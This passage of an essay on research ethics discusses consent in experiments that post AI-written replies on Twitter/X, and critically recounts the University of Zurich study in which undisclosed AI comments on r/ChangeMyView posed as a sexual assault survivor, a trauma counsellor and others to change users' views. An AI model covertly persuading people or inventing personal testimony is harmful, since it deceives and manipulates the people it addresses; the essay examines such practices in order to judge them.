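Larger experiments also involve more people who never agreed to take part. Bär and colleagues argue that users of Twitter/X consent to public replies when they accept the platform's terms of service. A university review board approved the experiment. When it was over, the researchers told the senders about it and let them withdraw their data.

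The terms of service are a weak argument for consent, because users who accept that strangers may reply have not agreed to let a researcher assign the reply at random and then analyse their posts for a fortnight. Explaining the study to them at the end is a better safeguard, but it comes too late to undo a reply that upset someone. The researchers also could not have asked for consent from the bystanders and targets who read the replies, because they had no way of knowing who those people were.

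Asking senders in advance has its own drawbacks. When Foote and colleagues did so on Reddit, as few as 9% of the people they invited agreed. At that rate, a researcher who needed 62,000 senders would have to invite about 690,000. The people who agreed would probably be more open to changing their behaviour than those who refused, and all of them would know they were being watched.

An experiment on Reddit shows how badly the alternative can go. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested whether AI could change people's views by posting AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a community where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots made more than a thousand comments and posed as, among others, a sexual assault survivor,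 a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. iAfrica reports that the researchers falsely told the models that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

The community's moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards. In April 2025 they told their users about it and complained to the university. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, objected that the comments were unrequested and undisclosed, but granted that people had reviewed them before posting. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical".

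The researchers apologised for breaking the community's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the decision. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes an email in which they wrote that "given the high societal importance of this topic, it was crucial" to run such a study even against the rules. An ethics committee had approved the study. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by that approval but said the principal investigator had received a warning.

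The defence has some force, because covert persuasion by AI is a real danger and people who know they are talking to a bot can't show how well a hidden one works. In a draft of their findings, the researchers reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's, measured by how often users marked their view as changed, and that users had never raised the suspicion that AI was involved. But an important question justifies only the methods needed to answer it, and it is hard to see why this one required an invented survivor of sexual assault. Users' failure to notice is also part of the harm, since they weighed testimony about experiences that nobody had had. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published, so users bore the harm of a study that other researchers can't properly examine.

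The Twitter/X experiment was much milder. Each sender received one reply, and nobody claimed to have been harmed. But the researchers designed the accounts to look natural, and the replies included no notice that a model had written some of them. Training on real effects would continue this practice indefinitely, so there would be no end point at which to tell people what had happened.

Some of the secrecy is avoidable. Researchers can ask a community's moderators for permission, as Foote and colleagues did. They can also label the bot, as Podolak and colleagues did in Poland. A label may change how people react, which is a problem for researchers studying what a hidden bot can do. But a developer who plans to label the bot in use should want to know how people react to a labelled one, and can learn this without deceiving anyone about who is writing.
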